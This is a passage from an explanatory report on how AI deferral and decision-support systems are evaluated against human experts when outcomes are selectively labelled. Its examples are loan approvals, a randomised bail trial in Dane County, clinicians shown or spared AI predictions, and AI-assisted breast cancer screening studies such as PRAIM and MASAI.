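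The worst weights are easy to find. For each action, the algorithm ranks the past cases by how much they add to the regret, gives the largest allowed weights to those above a cut-off and the smallest to the rest, and searches for the cut-off that makes the regret largest. It then adjusts the model and the deferral rule slightly to reduce that regret, and repeats.

If the cap is correct and there are enough records, a negative worst-case regret means the team beats the baseline. A similar formula gives the team's worst-case regret relative to the experts working alone, so a designer can check that both regrets are negative.

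Gao and Yin illustrate the problem with a group of cases that look identical in the data. Among 1,000 such patients, for example, treatment would give 500 a risk of −2 and the other 500 a risk of 0. Without treatment, the first group would have a risk of 0 and the second a risk of −1. The doctors can partly tell the two groups apart, and they treat 400 patients in the first and 100 in the second.

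| | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Patients whom the doctors treated (the naive estimate for a model that treats everyone) | −1.6 |
| All patients, as the doctors decided | −1.2 |
| All patients, if a model treated everyone | −1.0 |

A system that assumes ignorability compares a risk of −1.6 for the model with −1.2 for the doctors and gives every case to the model, which makes the average outcome worse. With Γ = 4, the worst case counts each of the 400 treated patients who did well as 1.25 patients and each of the other 100 as 5. That makes 500 of each, with an average risk of −1.0, so the system correctly leaves the cases to the doctors. The worst case matches the truth here because these doctors' decisions depend on unrecorded information as strongly as Γ = 4 allows. The system would make the same choice with any Γ above about 2.7 but would give the cases to the model with any lower value.

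Gao and Yin also prove that an ideal system would defer the cases where, given x, the experts' expected risk plus their cost is lower than the model's expected risk. An expert with unrecorded information can therefore be worth consulting even alongside the best possible model, because that model uses only x. The proof assumes that the true weights are known. Its result is a target for designers, but a system trained against the worst case may defer different cases.

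### How much of the evidence is simulated

Gao and Yin tested the method in four settings, and in each of them they created the unrecorded information themselves:

| Test | Real | Simulated or induced |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | Nothing | Everything |
| 10,459 home loan applications | Applicants' features, who fell behind on payments | Three officers, their decisions and private information, the size of gains and losses |
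| 7,288 patients from a stroke trial | Patients' features, outcomes under the treatment received | Three doctors, their decisions and private information, outcomes under each treatment |
| Sentences from scientific texts | Judgments of five annotators | Gains and losses, confounding created by deleting some of the records |

In the artificial data, the private information shifted the experts' odds by a factor of about 12. When the assumed cap on this factor was near that value, the team beat both the baseline and the experts. A model trained against the worst case but without experts almost never beat the experts. When the assumed cap was close to 1, the method did about as well as methods that ignore the private information.

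In the loan and stroke tests, the team did best when the researchers gave it the correct caps. It still improved on the baseline when the caps were too high, but by less. Methods that assumed ignorability improved on the baseline for loans, but not reliably for stroke patients. When the experts differed in what they knew, a version that chose among named experts, each with their own cap, did best.

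These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. They are weaker evidence that deferral would help in a real hospital, because the simulated experts privately knew which action would turn out better in each case. Real doctors also act on habit, bias and misleading impressions. The sentence data used real people's judgments, and the method again did best over a wide range of caps. But the researchers created the confounding by removing the worst outcomes from one group and the best from the other, so the confounding did not come from anything the annotators knew.

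### Choosing the cap

Everything now depends on Γ, which one officer's records cannot reveal.

One option, which Gao and Yin suggest, is to leave a recorded feature out of the propensity model and measure how much the estimated odds of each decision change. If leaving out income changes the odds of approval by a factor of up to 2, a cap of 2 means that the unrecorded information matters about as much as income. Gao and Yin add that a group of related features may be a better yardstick than a single one. But the unrecorded information may matter more than any recorded feature. In the loan example, all the files look the same, so leaving out a feature changes nothing. This method would therefore give a cap of 1, even though the officer's decisions depended heavily on the sign.

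Another option is to report the value at which the conclusion changes, such as 1.69 for the Australian loans, so that readers can judge whether the hidden information could be that strong. In the loan officer example, they would judge whether refused applicants could be 2.9 times as likely to default as approved ones, which someone who has sat in on the interviews might be able to do. A deferral system, however, has to assign each case without waiting for that judgment.

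Other evidence can rule out some caps. In the earlier example, a more lenient colleague's cases showed that at least 29.7% of all applicants would default, or at least 297 of the first officer's 1,000 applicants, apart from sampling error. Only 85 of those were approved, so at least 212 of the 500 refused applicants, or 42%, would default. That is 2.5 times the rate among approved applicants, so the colleague's records rule out a cap of 2.

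A very high cap, chosen to be safe, makes the worst case for any change look so bad that the system does best by copying whatever policy it is compared with, whether that means treating nobody or leaving every case to the experts.

### Testing a cap on loans with known outcomes

Researchers can test a cap by hiding known outcomes. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, did this with loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. The paper studies a model's largest errors, measured as the average loss among the worst 5% or 10% of cases. These errors can go unseen because past decisions may have left the cases a model gets most wrong unlabelled. Mansouri caps the odds ratio for default between unlabelled and labelled cases, the third kind of cap in the table above, and derives the exact range of average losses consistent with each cap.

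In 20 trials, Mansouri hid the outcomes of about 55% of the loans in a way that matched a cap of 3, then estimated the range for three models. With the correct cap, the estimated range contained the true tail loss in 11 to 14 of the 20 trials, depending on the model and the size of the tail. When the range was widened to allow for sampling error, it contained the true tail loss in 19 or 20 trials. For caps below 2, none of the ranges contained the true tail loss without this widening.

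The correct cap also prevented mistakes in ranking the models. For the worst 5% of cases, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided. Assuming ignorability ranked all 120 pairs across the two tail sizes, but 16 of them incorrectly. A bank could run a similar test on its own approved loans to check whether its method works for a given cap, but the test would not show which cap fits the applicants it refused.

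Mansouri also compared the three models on 390,644 applications from 2012, only 53,367 of which had become loans with known outcomes. Among those loans, a model trained to give extra weight to defaults had the lowest tail loss, at 0.661. Among all applicants, its estimated tail loss was the highest, at 0.813, compared with 0.733 for the best model. This reversal appeared even under ignorability, so it came from the different mix of applicants rather than hidden information. It also relies on extrapolation, because LendingClub had issued no loans to the 180,903 applicants with recorded credit scores below 660.

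When the range is too wide to support a decision, recovering some missing labels will narrow it more than recovering others. Mansouri's method ranks labels by how uncertain the outcome is under the cap and how much the outcome would change the model's large losses. Recovering about 16% of the hidden labels in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty at a fixed loss threshold, compared with 16% for labels chosen at random. A hospital could use such a ranking to decide which patients to trace after they went elsewhere for care. A bank cannot do this for applicants it refused, because there is no repayment to look up until someone makes the loan.

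## Randomised experiments on human decisions with and without AI

A court can run an experiment instead of guessing how much its judges' hidden information matters. Releasing defendants at random would be hard to defend, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a milder design, which randomises only whether the human making each decision sees an AI system's advice.

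Each group of cases still has selective labels, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable by giving them the same share of people who would offend if released, apart from sampling error.

Let N be the number of people per 1,000 who would not offend if released. Nobody can count them, since some are in jail. But each of them is either released or wrongly detained, so:

errors = (released and offended) + (N − released and did not offend)

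N is the same with and without the advice, so it cancels when we subtract one group's errors from the other's:

change in errors = (change in released who offended) − (change in released who did not offend)

Both terms on the right are in the court's records. Suppose they look like this, per 1,000 defendants:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 100 | 90 |
| Released and did not offend | 650 | 640 |
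| Detained | 250 | 270 |

With AI, the judges make ten fewer wrong releases and ten more wrong detentions, so total errors do not change. N could be anything from 650 to 900, so the error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 35%, but it is the same for both groups. If we counted only crimes, we would conclude that the AI prevented ten of them and miss the ten extra people wrongly in jail.

If a wrong detention is k times as bad as a wrong release, the second term is multiplied by k. The advice then does harm in this example if k is above 1 and good if k is below 1. D’Amour shows that the result depends on two figures that many evaluators already track:

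change in cost = (1 + k) × (change in failures) − k × (change in releases)

Here failures are released people who offend. In the example, with k = 1, this is 2 × (−10) − (−20) = 0. When the two groups have equal release rates, the last term is zero and each failure avoided counts twice, as it does in contraction.

The method needs ignorability only for the decision to show the advice, and randomisation guarantees that.

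### Bail decisions in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing, a court commissioner, whom the researchers call a judge, chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. In a random half of hearings, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or a new violent crime. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. Commissioners did not have to follow the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

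Earlier evidence on the score was inconsistent. *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* describes four studies that compared courts before and after they adopted the score. Two found more releases without bail and no change in missed court dates or new crimes. A third found that missed court dates fell from 30% to 24%, and a fourth found that they eventually rose. At least three evaluated the score as part of a package of reforms, so they could not isolate its effect.

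The interim data from Dane County cover 1,891 first arrests:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and score both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge chose a bond, score recommended bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose bail, score recommended a bond | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and score both chose bail | 149 | 173 |
| Disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the score reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Disagreement fell in both directions, and the share of defendants who got cash bail barely changed (25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it).

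The advice did not significantly improve accuracy. With new crime as the outcome, it did not significantly change total errors, wrong releases or unnecessary bail, either overall or for any racial or gender group examined.

They describe these estimates as relatively precise, but the standard error for total errors was 3.6 points, so the data are compatible with a change of roughly 7 points either way. In their power analysis, a trial of 2,000 cases has an 82% chance of detecting a 10-point difference but only a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point one. By the same calculation, a trial would need about 7,700 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

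A 10-point change in accuracy was always unlikely. If the score only moved judges' decisions towards its recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of them, so accuracy could have changed by at most about 5.6 percentage points. The interim results are therefore good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a modest one. They cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. The final report, which Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarised for the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, is the better source on the score itself.

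The method also requires that the advice affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. Researchers call this single blinding, because the defendant is supposed to be unaware of the advice. Defendants in Dane County were not always unaware of it. During the trial, the Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing at which the commissioner said in front of the defendant that the case was close and that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". This biases the results only if hearing about the score changes what defendants do after release, and any such effect seems unlikely to matter much.

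Spillover between cases is harder to dismiss. The same judges decided cases with and without the score, and a judge who has seen hundreds of scores may learn to anticipate them. Decisions in the two groups would then become more alike, and the trial would understate the effect of the advice. The researchers used only first arrests to reduce this risk, but a judge can still learn from one defendant to the next.

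### Replacing the judge with the score

The score never decided a case alone, so the trial can give only a range for how well the score would have done by itself. The analyst can compute the score's recommendation for every defendant, and only the cases where it differs from the judge's decision matter, as with the loan officer and the second model.

In the group without the score, the judge released 195 defendants for whom the score recommended bail, and their later behaviour was recorded. About a quarter of all defendants in the data committed a new offence, so suppose that 50 of these 195 did. Following the score would then have corrected 50 wrong releases and imposed bail unnecessarily on the other 145.

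The score would also have released 89 people for whom the judge set bail, and nobody knows whether they would have offended. In the best case for the score, none of them would have, and releasing them would avoid 89 unnecessary bail decisions. Even then, the score would make 56 more unnecessary bail decisions than the judge. In total, it would make between 6 and 184 more errors than the judge in 943 cases, depending on how many of the 89 would have offended. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by combining data from both groups, much as the records of two loan officers gave a narrower range than those of one.

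Their actual estimates follow this pattern. The score alone would lead to significantly more unnecessary bail decisions than the judge, while the difference in wrong releases is generally not significant. The data clearly favour the judge once an unnecessary bail decision counts at least 1.78 times as much as a wrong release. They do not clearly favour the score at any weight from 0.01 to 100. For non-white defendants, the score also makes significantly more errors in total than the judge.

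In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also looked at violent crime. For that outcome, the data favour the judge from a weight of only 0.35 upwards. Violent offences were recorded in just 5% of cases, so almost every extra bail decision is unnecessary by that measure.

The researchers then gave the facts behind the score to Llama 3, an open language model much weaker than current ones, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have imposed significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge, in every group of defendants.

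Much of this may arise because the score recommends cash bail more often than the judges imposed it (for 36% of defendants versus 25%), rather than because it is poor at identifying who is risky. When most people would not offend, a rule that sets bail more often can make more errors even if it ranks defendants as well as the judge does. As with the judges who overrode an algorithm, a comparison at equal bail rates would show whether the judge would improve decisions on deferred cases.

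The supplement also compares the judge with a rule that never imposes cash bail. The data favour that rule over the judge once unnecessary bail counts roughly twice as much as a wrong release. Unnecessary bail must be weighted almost that heavily before the data clearly favour the judge over the score.

### What counts as a correct decision

In all of these results, whether a decision is correct depends on one potential outcome, what the defendant would do if released on a signature bond. One potential outcome is enough for loans, because an applicant who is refused a loan cannot default on it. But a defendant who gets cash bail may pay it and then commit a crime.

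Ben-Michael and colleagues describe an alternative, proposed by Imai and colleagues in 2023, that considers both potential outcomes. It divides defendants into three groups:

- Preventable cases would offend if released but not under the stricter decision.
- Risky cases would offend either way.
- Safe cases would offend under neither decision.

The analyst then estimates how the advice changes the judge's decisions within each group. Suppose the advice leads the judge to impose bail on ten more people who would offend if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues would count ten fewer errors. But if all ten are risky cases, the court takes their money without preventing any crime. This problem would not arise if bail always prevented offending, because there would be no risky cases.

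However, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so estimating effects within these groups requires stronger assumptions. The list of groups already assumes that nobody would offend only because of the stricter decision, though someone might do so after losing a job while in jail. Ben-Michael and colleagues chose the single outcome to avoid such assumptions. That choice is better suited to studying how well judges predict behaviour than whether judges' decisions reduce crime.

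### Testing a deferral rule

The Dane County judges decided every case, so the trial tested decision support. Ben-Michael and colleagues also used its data to work out when a judge should follow the score, which amounts to a deferral rule. They let the score decide only where this would reduce errors even in the worst case consistent with the data.

The resulting rule follows the score only for defendants flagged for violence who also have fairly high ratings for the other two risks, and leaves everyone else to the judge. Even in the worst case, this lowers the error rate, but only by 0.4 percentage points, and the researchers estimated that gain on the same cases they used to choose the rule. Showing judges the score only where it seemed to help them would lower the error rate by about 1 percentage point, which is also well within sampling error.

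To test a deferral system directly, a court would randomly assign cases to two groups. In the first, judges would decide every case. In the second, the model would decide the cases it keeps and judges would decide the ones it defers. The earlier derivation applies unchanged, because both groups again contain the same share of people who would not offend if released. It gives the difference in team accuracy as a single number instead of a range.

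If the law does not allow a model to decide alone, a trial can test only the human half of the system. The court would run the deferral rule on every case, including those in the group where judges decide everything. It could then compare judges' decisions on the cases the rule selects, with and without the knowledge that a model had deferred them. For example, suppose the rule selects 200 cases in each group:

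| | Judge unaware of the rule | Judge told of the deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 30 | 28 |
| Released and did not offend | 90 | 72 |
| Detained | 80 | 100 |

Judges who are told about the deferral make 2 fewer wrong releases but 18 more wrong detentions, which makes them 8 points less accurate on these cases. Researchers could not have found this loss by analysing the judges' earlier records.

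The court would have to randomise whole judges or whole weeks, rather than individual cases, to capture the effects of hearing only deferred cases day after day. That would require a larger trial, because decisions by the same judge or from the same week tend to be similar.

### Doctors who knew the AI had abstained

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether experts behave differently when they know that an AI system has withheld a prediction. In selective prediction, the system hides predictions that are likely to mislead and leaves those judgments to the human. Researchers usually evaluate it by using decisions that people made without AI for the withheld cases, which assumes that people decide the same way when told that the system abstained.

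The experiment recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, mostly hospital doctors, with some nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none, and each condition has its own standard treatment. The cases had complete reference labels, so selective labels were not a problem, although the labels came from at least four physicians who reviewed each patient's records.

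Each clinician handled nine cases from a pool of 45, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a prediction for every condition and 134 to use a tool that sometimes displayed "the model defers to you". Before continuing, the second group had to confirm that a deferral meant the patient might or might not have the condition.

The researchers used the reference labels to decide what to hide, so that the results would not depend on how well a real system recognises its own mistakes. The tool hid 28 of its 135 predictions, about nine in ten of which were wrong. The table shows how clinicians did on those 28 judgments:

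| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its level without AI. But clinicians who knew the AI had abstained missed 42% of the conditions, compared with 31% when they worked alone. They missed as many as the clinicians who saw the wrong predictions.

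The fall in unnecessary treatment from 55% to 41% is experimental evidence, because random assignment determined who saw the wrong predictions. The rise in missed conditions from 31% to 42% is statistically significant, but it compares later cases with the first three, which always came without AI, and clinicians might have become tired or careless by the later cases. Tiredness would probably have increased unnecessary treatment too, but that hardly changed between the earlier and later cases, so the abstentions are a plausible cause. A third group that worked without AI throughout would have shown whether the abstentions caused the rise.

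Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Despite the check, some clinicians may have taken a deferral as a hint that the condition was absent. The tool also kept showing its predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn attention away from the condition it deferred on. If the second explanation is right, the problem may be smaller in a deferral system that hands over the whole case and shows no predictions. In an earlier wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people saw either the AI's whole output or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI.

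Experience with decision support tools might help clinicians miss fewer conditions when the AI abstains. With abstention, missed conditions rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had. But the researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

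The experiment took place online with written cases, so the effect could be quite different in size in a hospital. But even a smaller effect could reverse the choice between model and expert. Suppose that in a hospital's past data, doctors missed 31% of cases of a condition in one kind of patient, while a model missed 36%. A deferral rule based on these figures sends such patients to the doctors, who should catch five more cases per hundred. But if doctors miss 42% of cases when patients are deferred to them, the rule leads to six more missed cases per hundred than using the model would.

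Better labels for past cases would not prevent this mistake, because the 31% may be an accurate record of how doctors used to decide. An expert's decision has two potential outcomes, one if the case arrives in the ordinary way and one if it arrives as a deferral, and old records contain only the first. Gao and colleagues' training method and the bounds that cancel out deferred cases both treat the two as equal. So do the benchmarks, whose annotators did not know that a model had passed them a difficult image. Deferral could also make experts more accurate, if a lighter workload gives them more time for each case, so a designer cannot predict from past accuracy whether their decisions will get better or worse.

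## Breast cancer screening: simulations, trials and routine use

Researchers have tested deferral-like designs for breast cancer screening on old records, in routine use and in a randomised trial. The results help show whether experts' past decisions are a good guide to what happens once an AI system starts sorting their cases.

In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for more tests, which may include a biopsy. Of every 1,000 women in the German study described below, doctors recalled 42, biopsied 10 and diagnosed cancer in 6.

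### Biopsies and the cancers that appear later

Women rarely get a biopsy unless a reader was suspicious, so the labels are selective, and recall is the action that reveals the outcome. Unlike the outcome of a refused loan, a missed cancer often comes to light later. The woman may notice a lump before her next appointment, in which case the cancer is called an "interval cancer", or the next screen may find the tumour. Some cancers are never found because they grow too slowly or the woman dies of something else.

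If an evaluator counts only cancers found at the original screen, double reading has a sensitivity of 100% by definition, because the readers' own recalls led to every one of those diagnoses. If an AI system flags a cancer that both readers missed, the flag is not counted as a detection and may be counted as a false alarm.

Longer follow-up corrects some of this. McKinney, Godbole and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, compared an AI system with the original readers of old mammograms. For British women, they counted cancers confirmed within 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screen. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used the same window to test a later system on the records of 115,973 women:

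| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Flagged by the AI at the original screen |
|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screens | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screen | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

In the first row alone, the AI looks worse than double reading, which automatically scores 100%. On all 2,001 cancers, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader.

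The longer window also has problems. A tumour found three years later may not have been visible, or even present, at the original screen, so some of the "missed" cancers were impossible to find. The AI also gets credit for flagging the right woman for the wrong reason. It marked the precise lesion in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged. Nobody knows whether doctors would have found the cancers if they had recalled the women it flagged.

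Measured sensitivity therefore depends heavily on which cancers an evaluator counts. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures showing that German double reading finds about 70% of cancers. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports 73.9% in Danish records with 24 months of follow-up. Two of six studies of AI accuracy covered by *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* counted only cancers found at screening.

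Another remedy is to let the AI's flags lead to tests. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI system read every mammogram, and the AI could send a woman to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had cleared her. The AI's flags alone led to 98% as many cancer diagnoses as the two radiologists' flags (95% confidence interval 93% to 104%), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The humans in the conference could still dismiss a flag, so some cancers that only the AI suspected may have remained unconfirmed.

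### Simulated deferral on old records

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used 1.2 million examinations from eight German screening sites to simulate an approach they called decision referral. Their AI gives each examination a score from 0 to 1. It classes examinations below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and defers the rest to a radiologist.

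The researchers set the thresholds on separate validation data. In the configuration they highlight, the lower threshold left 97% of cancers above it and the upper one left 98% of normal examinations below it. They then tested the system at two sites whose images the AI had never seen, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, weighted to match a real screening population:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
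|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI with referral to the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The radiologist and the AI together did better than either alone, and the AI correctly cleared 63% of examinations without a radiologist. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, this would mean about 90 fewer false alarms and one or two more cancers found.

These data include only cancers that double reading had found. The single radiologist's 87.2% and the AI's 84.6% are therefore shares of what two radiologists found together, and the system could gain only by catching cancers that one of them had missed. The AI's share is much lower than the 98% in ScreenTrustCAD, where the AI's own alarms could lead to a diagnosis, although the two studies used different systems and thresholds.

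The simulation assumed that radiologists would decide the referred cases as they had before, and that nobody would overrule the AI on the others. Leibig and several colleagues worked for Vara, the company that makes the system and paid for the study.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final journal version 2023) introduced CoDoC, which adds a deferral rule to an existing diagnostic AI without changing the AI. CoDoC learns the rule from past cases for which the AI's score, the readers' decision and the cancer outcome are known.

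The designer chooses a number λ between 0 and 1 for the importance of sensitivity relative to specificity. For scores at which the AI would clear a woman, the benefit of deferring instead is:

benefit = λ × (share of all cancers that have this score and that readers recalled) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women who have this score and whom readers recalled)

Suppose the AI would clear every woman in a certain range of scores, which contains 10% of all cancers and 20% of all healthy women, and readers recalled half of those cancers and a tenth of those healthy women. Deferring the whole range to readers raises sensitivity by 5 percentage points and lowers specificity by 2, so with λ at 0.5 the system should defer. Where the AI would recall the women, deferral instead raises specificity, because readers cleared some healthy women, and lowers sensitivity, because they missed some cancers.

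CoDoC smooths these shares across neighbouring scores because a small dataset may contain only a few dozen cancers. Without smoothing, many thresholds can fit the past cases equally well but perform differently on new ones.

The main test used records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. The table shows two settings of CoDoC, both of which defer to the full double-reading process:

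| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Radiologists would read each case 0.7 times on average instead of 2.1. The second setting is more convincing because it is at least as good as double reading on both measures. The first lowers specificity by one point, which the researchers count as no worse because they allow a margin of five points. But that one point raises false alarms from 39 to 49 per 1,000 healthy women, an increase of a quarter.

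CoDoC's labels include cancers that double reading missed, which makes the comparison fairer than Leibig and colleagues'. But in one of the American datasets, the labels counted only biopsies within 120 days, and the original readers' sensitivity was 96.7%. CoDoC's evaluation reuses old decisions, as the German simulation does, and Dvijotham and colleagues write that prospective studies are needed to confirm the benefit.

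They also tested CoDoC on tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, where all 23,954 people in the data had a laboratory test whatever their chest X-ray showed, so the labels did not depend on the radiologists. Deferral raised the specificity of three of five commercial AI systems by 1.7 to 5.0 points. The other two were already so much better than the radiologists that even a deferral rule fitted to the test data would have added almost nothing.

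### Routine use in Germany

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, tested a later version of the Vara system in practice (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists still read every examination. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal, and if a radiologist cleared a highly suspicious one, a "safety net" alert prompted them to look again.

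Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software or their usual viewer. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI software. The choice was far from random, because radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the list of waiting examinations before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI software and then switched back to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom. This moved cancers into the control group.

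The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They estimated each examination's propensity e, the chance that it would be read with AI, from which pair of radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. They then used overlap weighting, which gives an AI-read examination a weight of 1 − e and a control examination a weight of e.

Suppose one pair uses the AI for 90 of 100 tagged examinations and 40 of 100 untagged ones, leaving 10 tagged and 60 untagged in the control group. After weighting, the tagged examinations count as 90 × 0.1 = 9 in the AI group and 10 × 0.9 = 9 in the control group, and the untagged ones count as 24 in each. Unlike inverse propensity weighting, this method never produces huge weights, but its result applies mainly to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group.

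| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, screening found 17.6% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with about the same number of recalls. If the weighting made the groups equally likely to have cancer, the comparison does not depend on the unknown total number of cancers, as in a randomised trial.

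Without the adjustment, the AI appears to increase recalls by 16%. The adjustment requires ignorability, meaning that for the same pair of readers and the same tag, the choice of software must be unrelated to the woman's risk. Also adjusting for age, breast density and screening round did not change the result. A placebo analysis, which should have found no effect, estimated one of 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so it does not rule out a moderate bias. Any remaining bias could also work against the AI, if radiologists moved suspicious-looking examinations to the viewer with the better zoom.

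More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts, and some of these would never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was 7.8% and not statistically significant. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have data on interval cancers, so they could not tell how many of the extra diagnoses helped the women.

In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%) of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, whereas the simulation by Leibig and colleagues had assumed that radiologists would accept every alert. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although the second reader might have caught some of these anyway. Only follow-up will show whether the rejected alerts included missed cancers.

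Radiologists also found cancers in examinations that the system had tagged as normal. They found 20 in 154,891 such examinations in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group, almost twice the rate. The "normal" tag may have made readers less watchful, but the numbers are small and the comparison is unadjusted.

The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations, which made up 56.7% of all examinations in the study. The AI group would have missed those 20 cancers, but its adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, with 15.0% fewer recalls. This analysis is the closest PRAIM comes to testing deferral, but it is another simulation, and it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations the same way if they saw no others.

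The evidence from routine use in Denmark is weaker. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. This comparison can't separate the AI's effect from other differences between the two sets of screens.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, which removed the problem of radiologists choosing when to use the AI. In the AI group, the system scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. About 90% of the AI group's examinations went to a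 single reader. The radiologists also had the AI's help in spotting suspicious areas.

The AI therefore determined how many people read each examination, but never made the decision on an examination alone. In an earlier analysis, screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, a 29% increase, and required 44.2% fewer readings.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the full results in January 2026:

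| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, a useful check on the readers because these cancers are found without a recall. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial still met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (p = 0.031).

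The sensitivity figures need care because each group's figure is calculated only from the cancers diagnosed in that group. Screen-detected and interval cancers together came to about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so, chance aside, about 1.2 per 1,000 remained undiagnosed in the control group.

If all those cancers would eventually cause harm, the control group's readers really found 5.0 out of 8.0, or 63%, and AI support raised sensitivity by about 18 percentage points. If none of them would ever have caused harm, AI support found 5.2 of the 6.8 harmful cancers, or 77%, a gain of only about 3 percentage points. Results from the next screening round could help narrow this range.

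### What the simulations predicted

The table compares the two simulations with the two studies of real screening. For CoDoC, it uses the setting that raised sensitivity.

| | Leibig and colleagues | CoDoC | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the AI decide alone? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Compared with | One reader | Double reading | Double reading | Double reading |
| Cancers counted | Found at screening | Found within 39 months | Found at screening | Found at screening |
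| Change in cancers found | +3% | +5% | +18% | +29% |
| Reduction in reading | 63% of one reader's work | About two thirds | Not measured | 44% |

The gains in practice were larger than the simulated ones, but this does not show that the simulations underestimated the gains from deferral. Leibig and colleagues could not count any cancer that both original readers had missed, whereas PRAIM and MASAI could. In PRAIM and MASAI, AI also helped radiologists with the cases they read, while the simulations used decisions that radiologists had made without it. The studies also differed in their AI systems, thresholds and screening programmes.

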